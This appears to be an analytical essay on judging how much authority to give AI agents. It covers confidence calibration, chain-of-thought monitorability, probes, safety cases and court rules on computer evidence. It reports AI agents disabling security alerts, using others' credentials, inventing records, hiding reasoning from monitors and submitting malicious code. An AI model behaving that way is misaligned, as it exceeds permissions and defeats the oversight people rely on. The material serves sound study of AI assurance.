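Monitoring an agent at work shows how it behaves in real use, without having to infer this from tests, and can find failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI reports that one of its agents turned off security alerts after a user asked it not to send Slack messages, because it took the request to cover automatic notifications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of that earlier model appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after the 24-hour review that preceded wider internal release.

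This evidence comes after the system has received its authority, so it supports keeping or extending authority better than granting it. Rare failures can also take a long time to appear, as the driverless car record showed, so OpenAI also has AI agents search for them by changing a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records. The searches show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

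Even in real use, a system may sometimes suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal work. At the same rate, the refund agent would treat about 46 of 6,000 requests a month as possibly unreal, and some of those might be from customers waiting for their money.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The shop can check the agent's payments against the courier's records and its own bank statements, which the agent's reasoning can't alter.

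## Can the system's own account of itself be used as evidence?

Besides a list of its past decisions, the refund agent could attach a probability to each decision, explain why it approved a claim, write out its reasoning and summarise its month's work. Engineers can also examine the signals inside the model. Much of this evidence takes little effort to collect, and some of it is available before any money is paid out.

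The model that makes a decision also produces the account of it. If a shop's model misreads $40 as $400 on a torn receipt, it may well report high confidence in $400, explain that figure, and enter it in the monthly summary. All of these statements would depend on the same misreading. An account is evidence that a decision was right only to the extent that the account would probably have been different if the decision had been wrong.

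### Stated confidence

A system's *stated confidence* is the probability it reports of being right. Stated confidence has good *calibration* if it matches the system's success rate, so that the system is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80%. It has good *discrimination* if it is higher for the cases the system gets right than for those it gets wrong.

A system can have the first without the second. Suppose two agents judge the same ten refund claims and each gets eight right:

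| | Uniform agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on the eight claims it gets right | 80% | 99% |
| Stated confidence on the two claims it gets wrong | 80% | 90% |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.81 |
| Pairs of a right and a wrong claim in which the right one has higher confidence | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a clerk decide which two claims to check. The overconfident agent is badly wrong about its chances on two claims, but a clerk who checks everything below 95% will find both mistakes without checking any others.

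The scores follow the formulas of Rabanser and colleagues. For calibration, they group cases by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. The overconfident agent's gap is one percentage point on eight claims and 90 points on two, an average of 18.8 points across all ten. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between each stated confidence and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. It reflects both qualities, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to represent predictability in their overall reliability score. Here it does not distinguish between two agents that a shop should treat very differently.

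In the Princeton tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, the airline customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have been training for calibration. A developer can improve calibration without making a model any better at spotting its own mistakes, for instance by lowering all its confidence figures by ten points.

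The τ-bench result is more relevant to a shop whose agent issues refunds, but the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished the task, when a live shop would already have paid the money. The shop needs that rating after the agent decides and before it pays, and the Princeton scores may not apply at that point.

### Handing over the hard cases

With a *threshold*, the agent acts alone when its stated confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a clerk. Colin's agent made 197 mistakes in 10,000 requests. Suppose it hands over the 500 requests it is least confident about. If its discrimination is good, those 500 might include 100 of the mistakes, and the error rate on the rest falls from 2% to 1%. If its confidence carries no information, the 500 include about ten mistakes, and the error rate on the rest stays at 2% despite the clerks' extra work.

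Calibration matters when the shop chooses a confidence threshold. If a wrong refund costs $40 and a clerk's check costs $2, a check pays for itself when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, provided the clerk catches it. The shop could then set the threshold at 95%, but only if the system is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Otherwise the shop has to work out the threshold from past cases.

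*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off that comes with a guarantee. Suppose the shop knows the right decision for 199 past requests, and the agent gave a probability to "approve" and a probability to "refuse" for each. The shop ranks the probabilities the agent gave to the right decisions from highest to lowest. If the 190th is 15%, the shop uses that as the cut-off and, for each new request, lists every decision to which the agent gives at least 15%. If only one decision is on the list, the agent carries it out, and if both are, a clerk decides.

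If the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, the right decision will be on the list at least 95% of the time. This is because the new request's figure is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking with the other 199, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 190. The guarantee doesn't require the agent's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. It would hold if they were random numbers, but most lists would then contain both decisions, leaving most of the work to the clerks.

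The assumption about the mix is called *exchangeability*, and it means that nothing about the requests depends on their order of arrival. It fails if the refund policy changes or customers learn what persuades the agent. The 95% is also an average over all requests, so the rate for disputed ones could be far lower.

A manager could also easily misread the guarantee as covering payments, when it covers only the lists. A list with both decisions on it always includes the right one, so the right decision can be missing only when the agent settles a request alone. If clerks take 40 of every 100 requests and the right decision is missing from five lists, the agent gets five of its 60 wrong, or about 8%. Later versions of the method can directly limit wrong payments as a share of all requests, under the same assumption.

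### Guessing

Some models rarely decline to answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with factual questions and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version of the test as having 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools.

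Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the rate in November 2026 was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Rates published in late October with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

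The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, and it had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest gives 59 wrong answers. A model that answers only 500 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives 55. Someone who sees only the answers will get about the same number of errors from each. But the second model declines to answer far more often, and a shop could send each question it declines to a clerk.

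Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the habit of guessing to tests that award points for right answers and deduct nothing for wrong ones. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The firm introduced an index that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that, in the first results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those results came from an older version of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with later ones, but the fall from 88% to 11% and 4% in Google's models is large enough to suggest that developers can change the habit if they want to.

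A refund agent mostly looks things up instead of answering from memory, so these rates are weak evidence about it. The shop can test the agent more directly by deleting the courier's record from 100 old requests and counting how often it still gives a delivery date.

### Explanations

When the agent approves a $45 refund, it can add a reason, and a clerk who finds the reason sensible may check its decisions less. Ferrario and Loi argue that an explanation contributes to trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and if people monitor the system less because of that justified belief. An explanation that only reassures the clerk fails the first condition, even if the clerk stops checking.

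Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations don't add to the direct user's trust in the system. In the shop, for example, this can happen because a clerk who reads and weighs the reason for each refund is still checking each refund. The explanation may improve the checking without reducing the need for it. But if explanations help clerks catch mistakes, the manager has grounds to check the combined output of the clerks and the agent less often.

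Experiments suggest that many explanations don't help people catch an AI's mistakes. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that displays that put a number on each factor in a decision had the same effect, while examples that let people reason for themselves improved their decisions. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people told the two apart better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

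An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept an agent's advice can look helpful while the agent is accurate. Priya, the clerk who weighed the agent's advice against her own view, got 78 of 100 claims right. Suppose persuasive explanations lead her to take the agent's good advice 70% of the time instead of 50%, and to resist its bad advice 50% of the time instead of 75%. She would then get about 79 right. But after the policy change that cut the agent's accuracy to 60%, the same explanations would lower her score from 71 to 68.

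Lumbroso proposes recording, with every important choice, the condition that would have reversed it. For example, "Refund approved because the courier has no delivery scan" implies that the agent would not have approved the refund if there had been a scan. The shop can check this by adding a scan to a copy of the request and running it again. Lumbroso calls this a reconstruction test because it checks whether a second reader can predict from the record what the agent will do when something changes. The test can expose an invented reason, but it can't be run if no reason was recorded.

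This makes an explanation much more independent of the agent, because the shop compares it with what the agent does, not with what else it writes. If the agent behaved as its notes implied on all 60 altered requests, the 3/*n* bound would put the share of misleading notes below 5% for requests and changes of those kinds. The test does not show that the decisions were right, because an agent could state its reasons accurately and still apply the wrong refund policy every time.

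### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model often uses this text to reach its answer, whereas an explanation it gives after a decision may cite reasons that played no part in it. The chain of thought is useful to the people and programs that monitor AI agents because it may reveal a plan that the answer leaves out.

A system's account of itself is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI, where they work, published the results in December 2026 and tracks these properties when it tests new models before release.

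One such property is how much a model has to write down. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models was about six minutes. Refund claims are not mathematics problems, but few would take a clerk 40 minutes, so an agent built on such a model could probably settle most claims without writing down the reasoning that mattered.

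Recent models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI and several universities built a test of more than 13,000 tasks that ask a model to alter its reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the 13 models tested in March 2026 succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives OpenAI's later figure for GPT-6 Astra as 60.9%, on reasoning roughly a page or two long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found the same trend when it told models to leave out particular content, though the models struggled to keep it out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

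These tests measure what models can do when told to, and UK AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers caution that being able to alter the text does not prove that a model intends to deceive. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, even without being instructed to hide anything. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

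The agent's written reasoning gives the shop better evidence that a decision is faulty than that it is sound. Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are faulty, and a monitor that reads the reasoning never raises a false alarm. If the reasoning reveals 90% of the faulty decisions, a decision that passes the monitor has only a 0.1% chance of being faulty. If it reveals 30%, the chance is 0.7%, not much lower than the original 1%. A sentence such as "the customer won't notice" would be equally alarming in both cases.

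A shop might be able to get more informative reasoning by paying for more computing power. OpenAI's researchers attribute part of the decline to how developers design and train models and to their wish to save computing power. They found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

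### Reports on finished work

An agent's report on its own work is further removed from the work than its reasoning is, and the agent has more room to choose what to include. Some of the Princeton researchers took part in another study that shows how such a report can go wrong. The team gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a $3,000 budget, and asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

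The agents also had to get their drafts reviewed by a second copy of the model and by outside software. In ten rounds on one paper, the model's reviews never recommended acceptance. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave that tool too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

The model's reviews of its own work were rather good evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that they raised many of the faults human experts later found, but that the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carried on in the same direction. So a model can be a fair critic of work it did badly, because its job as a reviewer doesn't depend on the paper being good. The study covers only two papers, and the experts knew that an AI had written them.

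The refund shop could copy the useful part of this arrangement. The manager, not the agent, would choose who reviews a sample of the month's refunds, and would receive every review instead of the agent's summary. Lumbroso also suggests requiring each report to name what the agent did not verify. The agent could leave something out of that list too, but the manager would at least have a definite claim to check.

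### Signals inside the model

Engineers can look beyond what a model writes and study how it works internally, a field known as *interpretability*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and computes its output from them. A common tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in the activations. For example, engineers could take the activations from several thousand past refund decisions, mark which decisions were wrong, and train a probe to give each new decision a warning score. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring because written reasoning has become less dependable.

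A model's activations are harder to censor than its text, because it can leave a sentence out of its reasoning on request but needs its activations to produce an answer. A probe might therefore detect doubt that the agent did not report, or a suspicion that the customer was not real, which is the kind of signal Anthropic looked for in Mythos 5.2. A probe will be much less useful for detecting a misreading. If the model has misread $40 as $400, its activations will represent $400 and may contain no trace of the mistake.

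A probe can also learn the wrong pattern. If most wrong decisions in the examples involved long messages, it may respond to length. Researchers can investigate by altering the activations and checking whether the decision changes as they expect. If it does, that is good evidence that the pattern affects the decision in those cases, though other patterns could also lead to it. Failing to find a dangerous pattern in a model with billions of adjustable numbers is weak evidence that none exists.

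Engineers have to measure a probe's error rate by comparing its warnings with known outcomes, as they would to check a model's stated confidence, and the result holds only for similar cases. Disasters are rare, so engineers would have to stage most of their examples, and a staged disaster may look different inside the model from a real one. Developers can also make a probe unreliable by training the model until the warnings stop, because the model may keep the fault but represent it in a way the probe cannot recognise. Written reasoning can become unreliable in the same way if developers train a model to avoid suspicious sentences.

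A shop can still use interpretability to decide which cases to test next. For example, it might show that Colin's agent was relying on attached photographs, even if the agent's explanations never mentioned them.

The shop can measure how much a probe adds to the agent's stated confidence. Suppose that out of 200 wrong refunds, low stated confidence flags 100 and the probe also flags 100. If the two signals were independent, together they would flag about 150. If they flag only 105, the probe has caught just 5 that stated confidence missed, and the other 95 would go through without a warning.

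## Who has to be convinced, and by what kind of argument?

Colin can collect audits, track records and test results until he is satisfied with the refund agent, but some of its mistakes will harm other people. If it wrongly refuses a $45 claim, the customer loses the money and the shop keeps it. When Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, they put road workers at risk. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project, a stranger had to deal with it. None of these people had given the system its authority or seen the evidence for it.

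Colin may act on a hunch about the agent when only his own money is at stake, but when his customers or others would bear the losses, he needs reasons that they could accept too. He has to write those reasons down so that someone with different interests can look for gaps in them. Engineers have a standard form for such an argument, and courts also have to settle who must produce it when the two sides disagree.

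### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and defence equipment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous vehicles on behalf of Britain's defence laboratory. They build a case from claims about the system, factual evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

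The claim "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support directly, so the writer of a case makes it more precise and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to rest on evidence. Every division needs a *side claim* explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

The refund shop handles 6,000 small refunds a month. Its main claim might be that wrong payments will cost no more than $300 a month if the agent sends refunds of up to $50 on its own, and that customers the agent wrongly refuses will still get their money.

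| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't send more than $50 for a claim | Engineers have read and tested the payment software that enforces the limit | The agent could pay a $400 claim in eight parts |
| Fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong | Clerks checked 3,000 refunds in a row and found no mistakes | The clerks may have read the agent's notes and not the courier's records |
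| Next month's requests will resemble the ones the clerks checked | The mix of claims has been steady for a year | Customers may learn that nobody reviews small claims |
| The agent will stay the same | The supplier has promised notice of every update | The supplier may not count a small change to the model as an update |
| Clerks will correct wrong refusals | Every refusal includes a link to a clerk | Customers may give up without using the link |

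If the claims about payments hold, the agent will send at most six wrong refunds a month of at most $50 each, so they will total at most $300. This limits the agent's monthly losses to $300 only if the side claim also holds, that the agent can lose money only through wrong refunds. If it can also hand out vouchers, its losses could exceed $300 even if every line of the table is true.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason for doubt a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a bank statement showing eight payments of $50 to one customer. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as a clerk's admission that she never opened the courier's records. The agent could still be right 99.9% of the time, but the 3,000 refunds would no longer be evidence of that.

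They suggest that assessors look for defeaters by writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is wrong. The shop can then change the system or collect more evidence. It might limit how much each customer can receive in a month, and slip some refunds it knows are wrong into the ones clerks check. It can only watch for changes in customers' behaviour, so the case would still include that doubt for readers to see.

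The intended readers affect what goes into a case. A manager writing only for the shop's owner could easily leave out the claim about wrong refusals, because such refusals save the shop money.

### Doubt about the argument

By the 3/*n* bound, 3,000 refunds without an error support an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A reader of the safety case may ignore the 95% and treat 0.1% as the agent's error rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates how wrong this can be.

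Suppose an assessor is sure to degree 1 − *x* that a system's failure rate is below *y*, and won't say anything more about it. The worst system consistent with that belief has a failure rate of *y* with probability 1 − *x*, and fails every time with probability *x*. The chance that it fails on the next occasion is then (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, which equals

*x* + *y* − *xy*

If a manager is 95% confident that an AI system's error rate on refunds is below 0.1%, the chance that the next refund is wrong could be as high as 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the error rate is higher, because in the worst case the system would then get every refund wrong.

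| Confidence in the claim | Claimed error rate | Worst-case chance that the next refund is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Below 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 95% | Below 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 99% | Below 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.91% | Below 0.01% | 0.1% |

Making the agent ten times more accurate barely helps a manager who remains 5% doubtful. Reducing the doubt to 1% helps a great deal.

In the worst case, there is a 95% chance that the agent gets about ten refunds wrong in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it gets all 10,000 wrong. The 5.1% is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the shop would never see that error rate itself. A shop that would notice within an hour that every refund was wrong has much less to fear from that outcome than one that checks its accounts every quarter.

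This worst case is also extreme, because nobody who has seen the agent handle one refund correctly can believe that it always fails. If the manager's 5% doubt came only from the length of a perfectly checked record, it would mostly concern error rates a little above 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues admit that the result is too pessimistic to be much use when it is based on prior belief alone, and they calculate how it changes as a system succeeds. An expert who is 99% confident in a failure rate below 0.05% starts with a worst case of about 1.05%, which drops to 0.057% after 50 successes. With the shop's figures, the same formula reduces 5.1% to about 0.14% after 50 correct refunds.

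That improvement requires the 50 cases to be representative of real use and whoever marks them never to miss a failure. A manager often doubts exactly these conditions. If the clerks read the agent's notes instead of the courier's records, their next 50 checks will have the same fault as the first 3,000, and the worst case will not improve. An outside auditor who works from the courier's own database could reduce the doubt with far fewer cases.

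As in conservative Bayesian inference, no run of successes lets the expert claim a rate better than *y*. Bishop and colleagues find that the expert can get past this limit by giving some probability to the system having no faults at all. They think experts could reasonably do this for a simple system that engineers have formally verified. The software that rejects payments above $50 might qualify, but an agent that interprets complaints would not.

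British regulators faced this kind of doubt in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its software protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A simpler hardware system backed it up, and a review found that this hardware was so dependable that the plant would be safe enough if the software failed no more than once in 1,000 times. The regulators accepted this weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues point out that, even so, nobody had stated how confident the regulators were in the figure or how confident they needed to be.

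### Paperwork and false precision

A safety case can also be a way to avoid thinking about safety. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so treated the work as paperwork. They left open about 40% of the hazards they listed and did not properly assess the fire risk that probably destroyed the aircraft.

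Ruth could write such a case for her refund agent. She is already sure it works, so she would look for documents to fill the evidence column and stop when it was full. A reader would see a tidy table and might trust the agent more.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the equipment instead of outside consultants. Listing defeaters, the ways a claim could fail, addresses the same problem by making it harder for the writer to assume that the claim can't fail. But a writer who wants quick approval can list only harmless doubts, so the case needs a reader who benefits from finding the serious ones. A customer group or an insurer would be a better reader than the shop's own managers.

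In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods of calculating numerical confidence in a safety argument. Supporters had usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible, but had seldom tested whether the method gave trustworthy answers in practice. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should rely on them to approve a critical system without much better validation.

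A calculation can mislead. Suppose the shop is 99% confident in each of four claims and 10% confident in a fifth, that the supplier will announce every change. The average is 81%. But if the main claim needs all five to be true, and the doubts are independent, confidence in it should be below 10%.

Bloomfield and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They call calculating confidence a research topic and expect that in many cases people will work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters. The formula from Bishop and colleagues is less vulnerable than most methods, because it needs one number for doubt and uses the worst-case assumption for everything else. But someone has to supply that number and may understate it. The formula is most useful for showing which part of a case needs work. It shows the shop that a better check on the clerks would help more than another month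 of clean refunds, whether the doubt is 3% or 8%.

### How AI developers argue that their models are safe

AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since they decide whether to release a model and people all over the world live with the consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic assessed whether the model might use the access people give it to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

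Anthropic's argument is structured much like a safety case. The company argued that its tests had found no sign of consistent harmful goals in the model, that the model probably could not carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed, and that monitoring and ordinary security would catch many attempts. It then considered specific ways the model could commit sabotage, such as inserting hidden flaws into code or weakening safety research. METR, which reviewed the report, agreed with the overall conclusion but thought parts of the reasoning needed more support.

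These grounds partly back each other up. If the tests missed a harmful goal, the model might still lack the skill to act on it unnoticed. But they can also fail together. A model good enough at recognising tests to hide a bad goal is probably also better at hiding sabotage from a monitor, and recent models have improved at both recognising tests and controlling their written reasoning. An argument that a model cannot do something also stops holding as models improve.

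The Mythos 5 incident weakens arguments of this kind more directly. Anthropic's audit before release gave no warning of it, so a clean audit is weaker evidence than it seemed, for other models as well. This gives readers more reason to doubt the argument about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong, because Opus 4.6 is a different model and the conclusion also rested on its limited abilities.

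"Very low" describes the risk if the argument is sound. Readers also need to know how likely Anthropic thinks it is that the argument is unsound, and by the formula above, that probability could easily be the larger of the two. A verbal rating does not separate them. Anthropic also chose the tests, wrote the case and decided that the result was good enough, so outside review matters more here than it would for a business whose customers can go elsewhere.

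### The computer that courts presumed to be right

In England and Wales, anyone who relied on a computer's output in criminal proceedings once had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament set this rule in 1984 and repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it was working.

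The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had asked for this change when the Law Commission consulted the public. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, for theft and fraud. Its evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which showed money missing from their branches. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes how the Post Office relied on the presumption in these cases. Courts sent some defendants to prison, and others lost their property.

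Sub-postmasters told the courts that the Horizon computer system must be wrong, but they could point only to the missing money. The law presumed that Horizon worked unless they produced evidence against that claim, which safety cases call a defeater. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that the evidence they needed was inside a system they could not access. The Post Office could get that evidence through Fujitsu but had no matching duty to disclose what might be unreliable.

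Even a very reliable accounting system can be poor evidence in this setting. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month, the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one branch out of 1,000, and five managers steal. The system is right about 99.9% of the honest branches, yet ten of the 15 shortfalls it reports are false. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so the overall success rate is little help in judging whether a particular manager is guilty.

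In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. By then there had been more than 700 convictions. Appeal judges overturned some of them, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash most of the rest.

After the scandal, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, in a consultation that closed in April 2025. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back the 1984 rule, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). They withdrew that proposal and in March put forward a milder one, under which courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew this too, after meetings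 with a minister who, according to one peer quoted in Parallel Parliament, preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. The presumption was still in force when that debate ended.

The government is cautious about reform because courts use computer evidence in huge numbers of cases, including driving offences, and the 1984 rule would now cover every text message and email. It therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an AI system's findings, and excluding what a device merely records. Supporters of reform answered that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence, and their criminal courts still function.

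Changing the burden of proof would not be enough if defendants still couldn't examine the system. In the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the computer. A refused customer is in a similar position, with only a message saying "claim refused", while the shop holds the agent's logs, the audit and the supplier's list of known faults.

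The Post Office is still opposing appeals by people it prosecuted when branches used Capture, the program that came before Horizon. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders) reports that the Post Office's chairman thinks it is unclear how far the convictions relied on Capture, and that other evidence may support the convictions. The board that advises the government on compensation replied in June 2026 that the Post Office had a blatant conflict of interest.

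### Making the proponent prove it

American federal courts may move in the opposite direction from the English presumption. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert witness must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule covers AI that an expert relies on, but it may not cover AI output presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group that drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. Lawyers usually expose weak testimony by cross-examining the witness, but they can't cross-examine a program.

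The committee responded with a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under that version, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the Rule 702 standards if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Some critics said the problem had not yet arisen and the committee should wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

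They also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert. Supporters of a strict rule wanted to require one every time. Their opponents thought unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable without anyone explaining it, which is close to the reliabilist's view that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's output. In May 2026 the committee chose a compromise. Its new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft applies only to AI and requires a party offering such evidence to notify its opponent.

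Suppose the shop sued a customer for fraud, and its only evidence was its agent's finding that she had faked a photograph of a broken vase. Under the draft, the shop would have to prove that the agent's method was reliable and that the agent had applied it properly to this photograph. An overall success rate of 98% would not be enough to prove the second point. But the judge needs to find only that the requirements are more likely than not met, so a judge with considerable doubts could admit the finding and let the jury decide how much weight it deserves.

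Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. In June 2026 the committee that oversees the rulemaking process sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the drafters then scheduled an October symposium, where they would consider whether the rule was necessary. Until a version takes effect, a party can still offer an AI system's conclusion through a witness who only operated the system, and no federal rule clearly requires that party to show that the system works.

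## How much authority does a given body of evidence support?

A judge may admit an AI system's finding as evidence and still have serious doubts about it. A shop that lets an agent pay its customers usually needs to be surer. How much surer depends on what the shop gains when the agent is right and loses when the agent is wrong.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose each correct refund the agent sends saves the shop $4 of a clerk's time. Each wrong one costs it $36, because the shop pays out $40 it didn't owe but still saves the $4. If the agent is right with probability *p*, a refund it handles alone is worth 4*p* − 36(1 − *p*) dollars on average, compared with leaving the refund to a clerk. This is positive when *p* is above 36/40, or 90%. More generally, if a correct action gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, letting the agent act unreviewed beats not delegating when its success rate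 exceeds

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

The formula compares the agent with a clerk who never makes mistakes. If clerks get 2% of refunds wrong, at $40 each, the agent has to be right only 88% of the time.

Colin's agent is right 98% of the time, so it would earn his shop about $32,100 on 10,000 requests. But it gets only 70% of disputed requests right, well below the break-even rate, and loses an average of $8 on each one it settles. If Colin gave the 300 disputed requests to clerks, the gain would rise to about $34,500.

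Now suppose the agent also deletes old customer records. A correct deletion saves the same $4, but deleting a record that the shop needs and can't replace costs $100,000. The break-even success rate is then 99.996%, or one mistake in about 25,000 deletions.

These two thresholds require very different amounts of evidence. By the 3/*n* bound, about 30 faultless refunds would make the shop 95% confident that the agent is right more than 90% of the time. Showing a success rate of 99.996% with the same confidence would take about 75,000 faultless deletions, or about ten years at 20 deletions a day. A manager who knew nothing beforehand and only wanted to break even on average could stop at about 25,000 by the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule, which would still take more than three years.

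### What a check is worth

The shop can also have a clerk review each refund before the agent sends it. If a review costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the mistakes, it saves *dL* on average for every mistake the agent makes. It is worth keeping while the agent's error rate exceeds

*c* / (*dL*)

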